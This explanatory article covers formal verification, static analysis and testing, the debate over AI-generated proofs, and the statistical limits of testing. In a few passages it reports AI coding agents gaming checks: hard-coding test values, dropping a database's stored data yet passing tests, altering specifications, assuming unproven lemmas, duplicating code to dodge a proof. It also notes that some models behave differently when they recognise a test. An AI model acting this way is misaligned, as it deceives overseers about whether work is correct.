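# Verifying software and hardware designs by analysis instead of execution, and the limits of oversight based on testing

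## Three ways to check a design: running it, reading it and proving it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit meets its requirements for every input. It is the strictest of several ways to check a design without running it. A design can be the text of a program or the code-like description from which engineers make a chip. Most software has never been formally verified, because proofs have cost far more than ordinary testing. Programmers instead run their code on examples, fix what fails and release the result. In 2026 AI systems began to write machine-checked proofs about widely used software, which raised the practical question of how much a design still has to be run before anyone can trust it.

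Any check compares a design with some standard. A specification is a precise statement of what the design must or must not do. The specification for a sorting routine might require the output to contain exactly the items in the input, in ascending order.

A much smaller function shows how the methods differ. The absolute value of a number is the number without its minus sign, and one line of code can compute it by returning −x if x is less than zero and x otherwise. The specification requires that, for every input x, the result is zero or more and equals either x or −x. Computers commonly store whole numbers in 32 binary digits, which gives 4,294,967,296 values, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Half of these values are negative and zero is in the other half, so the most negative number has no positive counterpart. On most machines, negating it produces the same negative number, so the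 function breaks its specification on that one input.

Java's own absolute-value function has this flaw, and its documentation notes the exception. Developers at OpenJDK, the project that maintains Java's standard software, called the behaviour "surprising, but true" in *add Math.absExact*, the proposal for a second function that stops with an error instead.

### Running it

Testing means running the design on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. For example, a tester gives the function −5 and checks that it returns 5. The probability that a million random inputs include the bad input is 1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296, or about 0.02%. An even chance of finding it would require roughly three billion random inputs.

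Those odds apply to inputs chosen at random. A tester who has seen the problem before tries the largest and smallest values first and finds the fault in one run. A computer can even try every input to a function this small, since four billion runs take seconds or minutes. But a function with two 32-bit inputs has 2^64 combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion runs per second.

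Fuzzing is a form of testing in which a tool runs a program on very many semi-random inputs to make it fail. It has found many bugs in compilers, the programs that translate source code into the machine code a processor carries out. *Formally verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2016) quotes the results of four researchers who spent three years feeding compilers random C programs from a generator called Csmith. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tried crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

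Simulation means running a model of the design, or running the design on a model of its surroundings. Chip designers do this before they pay for a chip. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) simulated a kernel, the core of an operating system, which has unlimited access to the hardware. In *seL4*, they describe linking a prototype of the kernel to software that imitated the processor, so that ordinary programs could run as if on a real kernel.

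### Reading it

A careful reader of the absolute-value function may miss the fault, because the line looks just like the textbook definition and is correct as mathematics. The fault comes from how a 32-bit machine negates numbers, so the reader, whether a person or an AI model, has to know this and remember it when checking the line. Java's developers called it an "easy to overlook case".

Static analysis uses a tool to examine code without running it, either to find faults or to rule them out. A simple kind looks for known mistakes. Error Prone, a checking tool for Java, has a rule for the built-in absolute value function. Error Prone's *MathAbsoluteNegative* describes a typical case, in which a programmer uses the function to make random numbers positive and very rarely gets a negative one. The rule exists because somebody had already made this mistake. A check for calls to the built-in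 function also misses the same calculation written out by hand.

A sound analysis never misses a fault of the kind it looks for. In Leroy's formulation, if a sound tool raises no alarm, then all executions of the program satisfy the property in question. An analysis that can miss such faults is called unsound, though many unsound tools are useful.

Sound tools raise false alarms. Suppose a sound tool records only a lower and an upper limit for each variable and ignores whether numbers are odd or even. Suppose also that a program accepts any 32-bit number but calls the absolute-value function only if the number is odd. The function fails only on the most negative number, which is even, so the fault can never occur. But the check for oddness doesn't change the tool's limits, which still include the most negative number, so the tool has to raise an alarm. A finer analysis that also tracked odd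 and even would avoid this false alarm but raise others elsewhere.

Model checking automatically explores every state a design can reach to see whether a property ever fails. For a controller of two traffic lights at a crossing, a model checker works through every reachable combination of lights and timers. It either proves that the lights are never both green or produces a sequence of steps that ends with both green. Each added component multiplies the number of states, so engineers often settle for a bounded proof, which shows that nothing goes wrong within a fixed number of steps. A bounded proof covering the first hundred light changes doesn't rule out a failure at a later change.

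### Proving it

To prove the absolute-value function correct, one writes down what must hold on each path through the code and then shows that it does. If x is zero or more, the function returns x, which is not negative. If x is less than zero, the function returns −x, and one must show that −x is greater than zero. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, explains the method on almost the same program.

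That is obvious in ordinary arithmetic, but the function will run on a machine with 32-bit numbers, so a proof in ordinary arithmetic isn't enough. A proof about a real program needs a machine model, which is a mathematical description of the processor, operating system or circuit in question. For this function, the model has to include the fact that negating −2,147,483,648 gives −2,147,483,648. This makes the claim about the second path false, so no valid proof of it exists. To complete the proof, the programmer has to address this exception explicitly. The programmer can restrict the specification to inputs above the most negative number, make the function stop with an error, or return the result in a larger format that has room for it.

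The verdict can depend entirely on the machine model. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, one of the field's founding papers, lists three things a computer might do when a result is too large for it: never complete the operation, return the largest number it has, or wrap around to the other end of the scale. Hoare considered only non-negative numbers, but the same choices apply when negating a number. On the first type of machine, the absolute-value function never gives a wrong answer, because it never finishes on the bad input. On the second, it returns 2,147,483,647, which is positive but one too small. Only the third type, which wraps around, gives the negative result.

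Programs with loops need one more idea, since nobody can write out a separate argument for each of an unlimited number of rounds. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. The makers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, give the example of a routine that finds the whole-number square root r of a number N. It starts with r = 0 and adds 1 for as long as (r+1)² is no greater than N. The specification is

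r² ≤ N < (r+1)².

The invariant is r² ≤ N. It holds at the start because 0 ≤ N. Each round preserves it because the loop adds 1 to r only after checking that (r+1)² ≤ N. The loop stops when (r+1)² > N, which is the other half of the specification. It must eventually stop because r keeps growing while N stays the same. Together, these steps prove that the program meets its specification for every N.

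Dafny's verifier proves many such facts by itself, but in this case it fails until someone adds the invariant by hand. Dafny's developers point out that a proof attempt can fail because the specification is wrong, because the program is wrong, or because both are fine and the verifier lacks a hint. With its original specification, the absolute-value function fails to verify because the program is wrong. The failed proof is a good place to start looking for the cause, but someone still has to find it.

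A finished proof is less ambiguous because a proof checker can verify it. The checker is a small program, such as the core of Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. For the square-root routine, it would reject a proof that didn't show that the invariant holds at the start. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) applies this to AI systems, which sometimes produce confident nonsense. If an AI writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again.

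Checking "without execution" therefore means checking without running the design under test, in this case the absolute-value function. The static analyser and the proof checker are programs that do run, and an AI model that searches for a proof may use a great deal of computing power over hours or days.

A proof still depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. For the absolute-value function, this includes the specification, the model of 32-bit arithmetic, the proof checker, and the compiler that turns the function into machine code. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy lists the trusted base of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes. Users had to trust the mathematical definitions of the source language and the processor's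 language, the parts of the compiler that the proof left out, the tools that built the compiler, and the proof assistant Coq. Leroy worried least about Coq. The definitions were the most delicate item, because no proof can show whether a formal definition of C matches what the language standard and working programmers mean by C.

### What proof used to cost

The idea is as old as the first computers that stored their own programs. According to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*, Alan Turing presented a paper called "Checking a large routine" on 24 June 1949, at the conference that inaugurated EDSAC, an early computer in Cambridge. Turing began with the example of adding five large numbers. The sum is tedious to check because each column depends on the carry from the one before, but if the person who did it also writes down the total of each column, a checker can confirm the columns separately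 and in any order. Turing argued that programmers should likewise supply assertions about the state of the machine at various points, each of which a checker could confirm separately. To show that the routine ends, they should name a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops.

Turing's example computed factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) by repeated addition. The text, which Leroy reproduces, contains a remark in brackets that the answer is right only if it stays below 2^40, and that the argument ignores this condition. The factorial of 15 is already too large. One of the earliest program proofs therefore set aside the same kind of limit that makes the absolute-value function fail. In *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, Filliâtre wrote out a modern version with its invariants for the proof tool Why3, and it also uses whole numbers of unlimited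 size.

Turing's paper had little immediate effect. Floyd (1967) turned the approach into a formal method in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*. He attached a logical formula to each arrow of a flowchart and gave a rule for each type of step, used to check that if the formula before the step is true, the formula after it will be true as well. If every step passes and the formula at the program's entrance is true, the formula at its exit will be true when the program gets there, however long the run takes. Floyd also saw that a machine could do much of this work, with the programmer supplying formulas only for the entrances and one point in each innermost loop.

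Two years later Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to the text of programs. In today's notation, {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before the program S runs, Q will be true when it finishes. Hoare gave rules for deriving such statements and used them to prove, in twelve lines, that a program correctly divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The invariant is x = r + y × q, where q is the quotient so far and r is what is left over. The proof covers only runs that finish. Showing that the loop ends takes a separate argument, and the loop never ends when y = 0. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, consider Hoare's method the most influential way of verifying programs, mainly because its rules follow the structure of the program text and so can be extended as the language grows.

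Hoare also argued for proofs on economic grounds, since testing often took more than half the time of a programming project and errors found after release cost even more. But Hoare did not expect proofs of serious programs to become common until much more powerful techniques were developed, and that forecast held for decades.

The seL4 kernel is the best-known example of how much work a proof can take. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Klein and colleagues, designing and programming it took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Eleven of those went into seL4 itself and most of the rest into reusable tools and libraries. The finished proof, written for the proof checker Isabelle, is 200,000 lines long. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants. The team had to prove that every kernel operation preserved each of them, even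 when the operation seemed unrelated to the invariant.

The proof still assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct, and the team relied on ordinary tests for some operations on the processor's internal memory. The project has since reduced one of these gaps by extending its proofs to binary code, as described in seL4's *Verification*.

Before the proof of the kernel's C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had turned up 16 defects. The proof turned up another 144. The two counts are not a fair comparison of testing and proof, since nobody had set out to test the kernel systematically, but 144 is a large number for a program of that size that people were already using.

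CompCert took less work. Leroy put it at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 14% defined the compiler's algorithms and 76% proved them correct. By 2016 it covered more of the C language and had grown to 60,000 lines and six person-years. Outside researchers tested several compilers with the fuzzing tool Csmith, and in early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only one in which they could find no wrong-code errors, despite spending about six years of processor time on it.

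Kleppmann calculates that seL4 took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for each line of the kernel, and guesses that a few hundred people in the world knew how to do such work. Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs cost less than proofs would have, especially for developers, because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Proof is easier to justify where failure is very expensive. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a second, similar kernel would take only six person-years. They also compared their costs with an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for one of the stricter security certifications. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost $87 million and given less assurance than the proof. Proof was therefore already economical for a few thousand lines of critical code, but too expensive for almost everything else.

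Expert labour was the main expense in all these projects. In early 2026 a specialist had an AI system produce a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in about four days (*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026). A comparable proof by hand had taken several months.

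## Three views of how far analysis can go

As proofs have become easier to produce, people who work on software correctness have divided over how to use them. Some now expect proof to replace most testing. Others expect most ordinary code to remain unproved, and would have an AI model read it carefully instead. Many engineers who already use proofs still test what they build by running it, and see no reason to stop.

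AI coding puts the same pressure on all three views. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) points out that programmers understand less of a program when it was written by an AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself using tools such as file search. Agents also make proofs quicker to write. Once writing code takes very little time, most of the remaining room for improvement is in checking it.

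### Proof can take over most testing

Kleppmann argued for this view in December 2025. In February 2026 Leo de Moura, who created Lean, made a similar case. Put together, the argument of Kleppmann and de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, is:

1. A test checks only the inputs that somebody runs. A proof covers every input the specification covers, including cases nobody thought of testing.
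2. An AI system's mistakes in a proof do no harm, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof.
3. Cost was the only thing that kept proofs out of ordinary software, and AI is removing it.
4. Writing a specification is easier than writing the proof or the optimised program.

Conclusion: proof can take over most of the checking that people now do by testing and reviewing code.

De Moura argues that it is hard to quantify how much confidence passing tests justifies, and that a system under pressure to pass a fixed set of tests can end up fitting only those tests. De Moura's example is a C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents, which de Moura says contains hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still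 passed the tests. A proof would have stopped that agent only if the specification required the database to keep its data. That requirement is easy to write down, but somebody has to think of it, whether to specify it or to test for it.

De Moura also gives an example involving TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Suppose an AI system rewrites a TLS library and the new code passes every test, but its running time varies slightly with the secret key. An attacker who measures the time can learn something about the key. Tests that compare outputs miss the leak because the outputs are all correct. An attempt to prove that the running time never depends on the key would fail, exposing the leak. De Moura acknowledges that such a proof has to include timing and memory access, which most proofs about programs leave out.

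De Moura argues that the checker should be a few thousand lines long, short enough for people to audit completely, and independent of the company that supplies the AI. He also wants other programmers to write independent versions as cross-checks. In Lorica's interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), he adds that users can already export a Lean proof and run it through several checkers, two of which are themselves verified.

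As a shortcut, De Moura also suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, this program could try every order of the items until it finds one that is ascending. It would be too slow for a long list, but it defines the right answer. An AI system then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. This works well for sorting or compression, where a simple version exists, but it is less clear what the simple version of a web browser would be.

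Kleppmann makes the boldest claim, that programmers needn't read a program if the AI system that wrote it proves that it meets the specification, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces. Kleppmann expects that the main obstacle will soon be persuading people that proof has become practical. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses the term "vericoding" for the same division of labour, in which a person writes the specification and the AI writes both the code and the proof. The position paper *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* applies the idea to measuring AI systems, proposing that they get credit for a program only if it comes with a proof.

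The most urgent argument for this view comes from security. Galois, a formal methods company, starts from the fact that an attacker needs only one bug while a defender has to find them all. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that finding and fixing bugs faster will never be enough now that attackers have AI tools too, and that defenders should instead prove that critical components contain no bugs of a given kind. Specifications are also less of a problem here, because a rule against reading memory outside the area set aside for the data applies to almost any program, whatever its purpose.

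Galois sells this kind of work and de Moura leads the development of Lean, so both have an interest in the conclusion. The trading firm Jane Street would be paying for proofs, so its change of mind is better evidence about cost. Yaron Minsky of Jane Street had told people for 25 years that the firm wasn't interested in formal methods, outside special cases such as hardware. The firm's *Formal methods and the future of programming* (2026) announces a team to work on them. Minsky gives two reasons besides cost: people spend too much time checking what AI agents write, and agents do better work when a tool identifies exactly what is wrong. However, the announcement is evidence of what the firm expects from proofs, not of what they have saved it so far.

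### Careful reading is often good enough

Most programs have no formal specification, and their owners will never write one. For such code, Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, propose that an AI agent should read the code under strict rules about evidence. Both work at Meta, and their main use for the method is judging patches, which are proposed changes to a program. Their case is:

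1. A proof needs a formal description of what the code means. Producing one is impractical for ordinary projects that mix many languages and frameworks.
2. Running the code is also expensive, because every project needs its own working environment before its tests will run.
3. An AI agent can search a project's files and trace what the code would do, and it guesses less when it has to give evidence for each claim.
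4. Some decisions can tolerate a small share of wrong verdicts.

Conclusion: careful reading is often good enough, and it applies to code that nobody will ever formalise.

Ugare and Chandra leave the point about tolerance mostly implicit, but the argument depends on it. One use they have in mind is training AI models to write code. A model in training produces many patches, and each needs a score. If another model can judge the patches by reading them, the developers don't have to run them all, and a few wrong scores may not matter much.

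In this method, called semi-formal reasoning, the agent fills in a template to decide whether two patches would give the same test results. The agent states what each patch changes, follows each test through the code, and predicts whether the test will pass. If it concludes that the patches differ, it must name a test that shows the difference. The answer is in ordinary language, so a proof checker cannot check it, but a person can see which steps the agent took.

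One of their examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Two patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year, including years before 1000. One patch calls a function named "format" and keeps the last two characters of the result. Python has a built-in function of that name, and with it both patches would turn the year 476 into 76. An agent without the template assumed the patch used the built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, the agent searched for the definition and found that the Django file has its own "format" function, which expects a date instead of a number, so the patch that calls it would crash. As with the absolute-value function, the line looks correct, and a reader needs information from outside it to see the error.

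A reader can notice that code conflicts with a rule nobody wrote down, whereas a test needs an expected result and a proof needs a specification. Ugare and Chandra don't stress this advantage of reading. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns programs that break such implicit rules. These faults rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program that shows a customer somebody else's invoice may run smoothly. An AI model can often infer from names, comments and the surrounding code that this is wrong, though it can also infer a rule that the developers never intended.

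Advocates of proof answer that nobody can tell a sound reading from a plausible one without redoing the work. De Moura's example is Heartbleed, a fault in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed private data and went unnoticed through two years of code review. An AI model may do better than those human reviewers, but de Moura also worries about attackers who plant faults designed to look harmless. A low error rate doesn't protect against an attacker who can choose where the errors occur. Ugare and Chandra themselves report that an agent can build a detailed chain of reasoning, miss one relevant piece of code and confidently reach the wrong conclusion.

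The claim that most code is impractical to formalise has also become weaker since they wrote. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, explains that working on compiled code helps because many languages compile to the same machine code, so one model of the machine can replace a separate model of each language. This approach helps less with Django, since Python programs usually run through an interpreter and are not compiled to machine code in advance. It also doesn't specify what a particular website is supposed to do.

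### Running stays necessary

The people who make this argument mostly know proofs well, and several build or use verification tools. Their reasoning is:

1. A specification leaves things out, and some parts of a program have no useful specification at all.
2. A proof is about a model of the machine, and the real machine can differ from the model.
3. Much of what matters is physical or depends on people, such as behaviour under heavy load, failing hardware, or whether a screen is easy to use.
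4. Running the real system can reveal problems that nobody thought to specify or model.

Conclusion: even proved code still has to be run.

In 1979, *Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs* argued that proofs would never do for software what they do for mathematics, partly because real programs keep changing and their specifications are so complex. The claim covered proofs "no matter how obtained", so AI's ability to produce proofs easily doesn't refute it by itself. That ability does weaken the objection about change, because an AI agent can repair a proof after the program changes.

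*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes an experiment at the software company Tweag. Arnaud Spiwack, who has a doctorate in formal proof, set out to write almost nothing but specifications and let an AI agent produce the program and all the proofs. The program was a small SAT solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true. The agent was good at proofs. It added extra lemmas in other files when a proof needed them, fixed old proofs when the code changed, and usually produced a helpful counterexample when it decided that a statement was false. The job went much faster than writing the program and its proofs by hand, but Spiwack thinks that writing the program by hand without proofs would have been faster still.

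Specifications caused much of the delay. The solver had a simple one, but the command-line interface and the code that reads the input had none worth writing. The main invariant, which the proof of the solver depended on, was about 50 lines long. Spiwack left parts of it out, and the agent spent a long time on each faulty version before the mistake was found. Better AI may solve this particular problem, because an invariant is a step towards the proof and an agent can look for it. De Moura reports that Claude Code already finds, within minutes, most of the invariants needed for simpler network protocols.

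Better proofs won't reveal flaws that a specification doesn't rule out. Even a specification that fully describes a program's results doesn't determine how the program should compute them, so an agent can meet it with awful, slow code. Spiwack therefore had to read the generated program carefully, which Kleppmann hopes to make unnecessary. The agent also altered the specification, assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove, and once duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a rewritten version was correct.

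Those tricks expose a gap in the claim that an AI system's mistakes in a proof do no harm, because the proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Spiwack's remedy is to keep the important statements apart from the thousands of lines of proof, so that any change to them stands out. That should catch a changed specification, but only if someone reviews the statements.

Spiwack describes this as a single small experiment and declares an interest in selling this kind of expertise. The experiment is good evidence that specifications are incomplete, but weaker evidence for testing, because Spiwack responds to an incomplete specification by reading the code and says little in the article about running it.

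Others come closer to arguing for running the code. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a developer of the testing library Hypothesis, argues that something can go wrong at each step from the property people want to the specification, the program and reality. Hypothesis skips the specification and tests the program directly against the property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) wrote *The proof is in the spec* for the verification company Runtime Verification, in response to a report that an AI model had turned part of Anthropic's software into Lean and found enough bugs for 16 fixes. They welcome the result but note that finding bugs doesn't establish that the code is correct. They think the difficult work is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

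Keles adds that people can check a failed test more easily than a proof. Anyone can run the input from a bug report and see the wrong result, but a proof has no such simple check, and one mistake in its trusted base can invalidate it. Keles would name the properties proved about a piece of software instead of calling it "formally verified". The parts of a program closest to its users are the hardest to verify, because no formula can determine whether a screen layout is right.

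Amazon's cloud business, AWS, combines the methods. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. The developers proved security properties of a version written in Dafny. Customers use a faster version written in Rust, which the proof doesn't cover, so the team runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the answers. De Moura would presumably rather prove the two versions equivalent, and for a program like this that may come to take less work than testing.

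Overload is harder to dismiss. When a busy service responds slowly, its customers' computers often give up waiting and send their requests again. The repeated requests add to the load, so the service can stay overloaded after the original surge has passed. Brooker and Desai call such failures one of the most important causes of cloud outages. They explain that proofs tend to miss them because the properties usually proved state that nothing bad ever happens or that something good eventually happens, and this behaviour fits neither neatly. Every component can meet its specification while the service as a whole is useless, which is a problem for De Moura's argument that components proved against a shared specification will work correctly together.

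AWS engineers study overload in simulations. They also break real systems on purpose, for instance by making a server fail. Amazon ran 733 such experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024. Engineers discover many new kinds of failure when systems run. As an advocate of proof can point out, they could add each one to the specification, but only after discovering it.

### What all three concede

Nobody in this debate thinks a proof can be better than its specification. Kleppmann expects the hard part to become making sure that the proved properties are the ones people care about. De Moura adds that for a voting system or a medical device, deciding what counts as correct involves values as well as logic. Ugare and Chandra start from the fact that real code often has no formal specification.

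All three also rely on running code at some point. De Moura's main example is an AI agent's translation of zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The agent ran the library's existing tests on the Lean version before proving anything about it. De Moura calls testing and proof complementary, and Minsky calls tests "incredibly valuable". Ugare and Chandra checked their agent's verdicts on patches against real test results.

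Advocates of reading accept that it gives no guarantee, and Ugare and Chandra suggest combining it with formal methods. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared an AI bug-finding system with a fuzzer on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Each found flaws that the other missed, and Groß recommends using both.

Several sceptics have also softened their objections about cost. Spiwack calls the evidence that proofs are getting cheaper "pretty strong", and Keles wrote in November 2026 that AI had brought formal verification into the mainstream.

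### Five questions that evidence could answer

1. When a design passes its tests, how likely is it to fail on inputs that nobody tried? If engineers can measure this and the risk is low enough for ordinary software, much of the case for proving such software disappears.

2. Which questions about programs does mathematics put beyond every general method, and do they arise for the programs people actually write? Ugare and Chandra note that no method can decide in every case whether two programs behave identically, which is why they asked only about test results. A limit that often affected practical programs would count against both proof and reading.

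3. As AI systems move from a compression library to a database or an operating system, how quickly does the cost of specifying and proving the software grow? Kleppmann and de Moura need it to stay below the cost of the bugs that the proofs prevent.

4. How often does an AI model reach the wrong verdict on code it has only read, and which faults does it miss? An error rate that is acceptable for scoring practice patches may be far too high for an encryption library.

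5. How often do people find faults in proved systems, and where do those faults lie? In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need in order to run. If most faults lie in unproved code like this, engineers have a reason to extend the proofs. If most lie in specifications and machine models, they have a reason to keep running the system.

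## How much a passed test can show

A clean test record puts a limit on how often a program is likely to fail. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its uses, and one use has no effect on the next. A single test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests all pass with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If a program fails once in 1,000 uses, a hundred tests have a 90% chance of all passing, so a hundred passes are weak evidence against that failure rate. Three thousand tests would have only about a 5% chance of all passing, so a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can say with 95% confidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

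The same calculation works for any small failure rate p. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and the denominator is about −p, so the tester needs roughly 3/p passes for 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 4.6/p passes, or about 50% more. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many passes.

Here, "95% confidence" means only that a program with a failure rate of p or worse would pass all the tests at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular program has a failure rate below p also depends on what the tester knew about it beforehand.

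The rule applies to hours of operation as well as to separate uses. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure.

### Software that lives depend on

Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft has to meet roughly that standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

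One of two shortcuts Butler and Finelli examined is to remove bugs as they appear, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, a program still failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was fixed and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate for a flight system that handles ten inputs a second. Testers would wait about 340,000 years for the last of these bugs to appear.

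The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that three particular versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that the whole system almost never fails.

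Butler and Finelli found that testing is practical for one kind of system, which receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can expect to reach the same target in about 1.3 years. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so tests of that length would run no faster than normal operation.

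Littlewood and Strigini, two reliability researchers in London, reached much the same conclusion in a separate 1993 paper, writing that nobody had a way to validate ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they thought this still held, although cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. When a simulated test is very long, the main doubts are about the simulation and the test oracle, which decides whether each answer is right. If the oracle makes the same mistake as the program, even three billion passes are little evidence that the program is correct.

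Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail on one demand in 10 million. For a newer reactor design, the limit was one in a billion, which raises the number of failure-free demands required by the 3/p rule from 30 million to 3 billion.

Some engineers took these numbers as a reason to stop asking for failure probabilities for design faults, since nobody could demonstrate them. Others used the same difficulty to defend certifying aircraft software based on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini replied that people need probabilities even to argue about which practices make accidents rarer. They also said they had not set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on what else is known about it.

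The main later answer relies on that other knowledge. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) start from the finding that road tests alone would take an infeasible number of miles to show that self-driving cars have very low accident rates. They combine the test results with what engineers had good reason to believe before the tests began, so a strong safety argument from the design can reduce the mileage needed.

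Such an argument may itself be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments failed badly. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that an aircraft has at most a one-in-a-million chance of an accident per mission. If nothing is known about the other 10%, the worst case is that the aircraft crashes every time, and the overall risk is

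0.9 × 10^-6 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1.

Safe operation soon rules out the highest failure rates. An aircraft that crashed on half its missions would have less than one chance in a thousand of surviving ten. Bishop and colleagues show that the upper limit on the risk falls with each safe mission and gradually approaches the original one in a million. This helps regulators decide how cautiously to expand a system's use, but most of the evidence arrives after people have started to depend on the system.

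### What the 3/p rule takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in a test as in service. A fault in SQLite, a widely used database library, shows what happens when tests don't resemble real use.

Few programs are tested more than SQLite. Its developers maintain 590 times as much test code as program code, and one of their fuzzers tries about 500 million cases a day. Yet in March 2026 they fixed a bug that had probably been there since 2010. In one of its modes, SQLite first writes new data to a log and later copies the log into the main database file. If another connection writes at a particular moment, SQLite can record part of the log as copied when it hasn't been. Those changes never reach the database, which is left corrupt. The developers could reproduce the fault only by adding code that forced this timing.

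The networking company Tailscale controlled the copying itself and did it unusually often. Tailscale's *How we tracked down a 16-year-old SQLite bug* (2026) describes 19 cases of corruption in six months. SQLite's developers estimate that, for users in general, the bug was no more common than a failing disk drive or a memory error caused by a cosmic ray. Both accounts can be right, because a program's failure rate depends on how it is used. A test record based on typical use could have been accurate for almost everyone and badly wrong for Tailscale.

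Tailscale's failures also came in clusters, sometimes hours apart and sometimes weeks apart. The nineteen failures in six months averaged one every nine or ten days. By the 3/p rule, which assumes that a failure is equally likely every day, about four weeks without one should have been good evidence that the rate had fallen. But the corruption returned after six quiet weeks between October and December.

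The second assumption failed in a bug that affected Anthropic's Claude models in August 2025. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then choosing among the likely ones. A routine called top-K finds the K most probable tokens. Anthropic used a faster, approximate version that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but a fault in the compiler for Google's TPU chips sometimes caused it to drop the most likely token.

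According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip handled together). It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so an engineer who turned them on to look for the fault could change or hide it. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

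Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released the change to a small group first. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Complaints from users helped the engineers isolate it. A compiler fault's behaviour changes by accident, but some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

### What better testing adds

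One way to improve on running typical inputs and counting the passes is to measure coverage, the share of a program that the tests exercise. Statement coverage counts the lines that run at least once. Branch coverage is stricter and requires each decision to go both ways. SQLite's tests reach 100% branch coverage of the core library. They also reach 100% on a still stricter measure from aviation, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

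Coverage is most useful for finding untested code and much less useful for judging code that the tests reach. For the absolute-value function, the inputs 5 and −5 cover every line and both branches, and both give the right answer, but the one bad input takes the same branch as −5. Coverage measures could not reveal the SQLite bug for a different reason. They record which code ran, but the fault depended on the exact timing of two connections.

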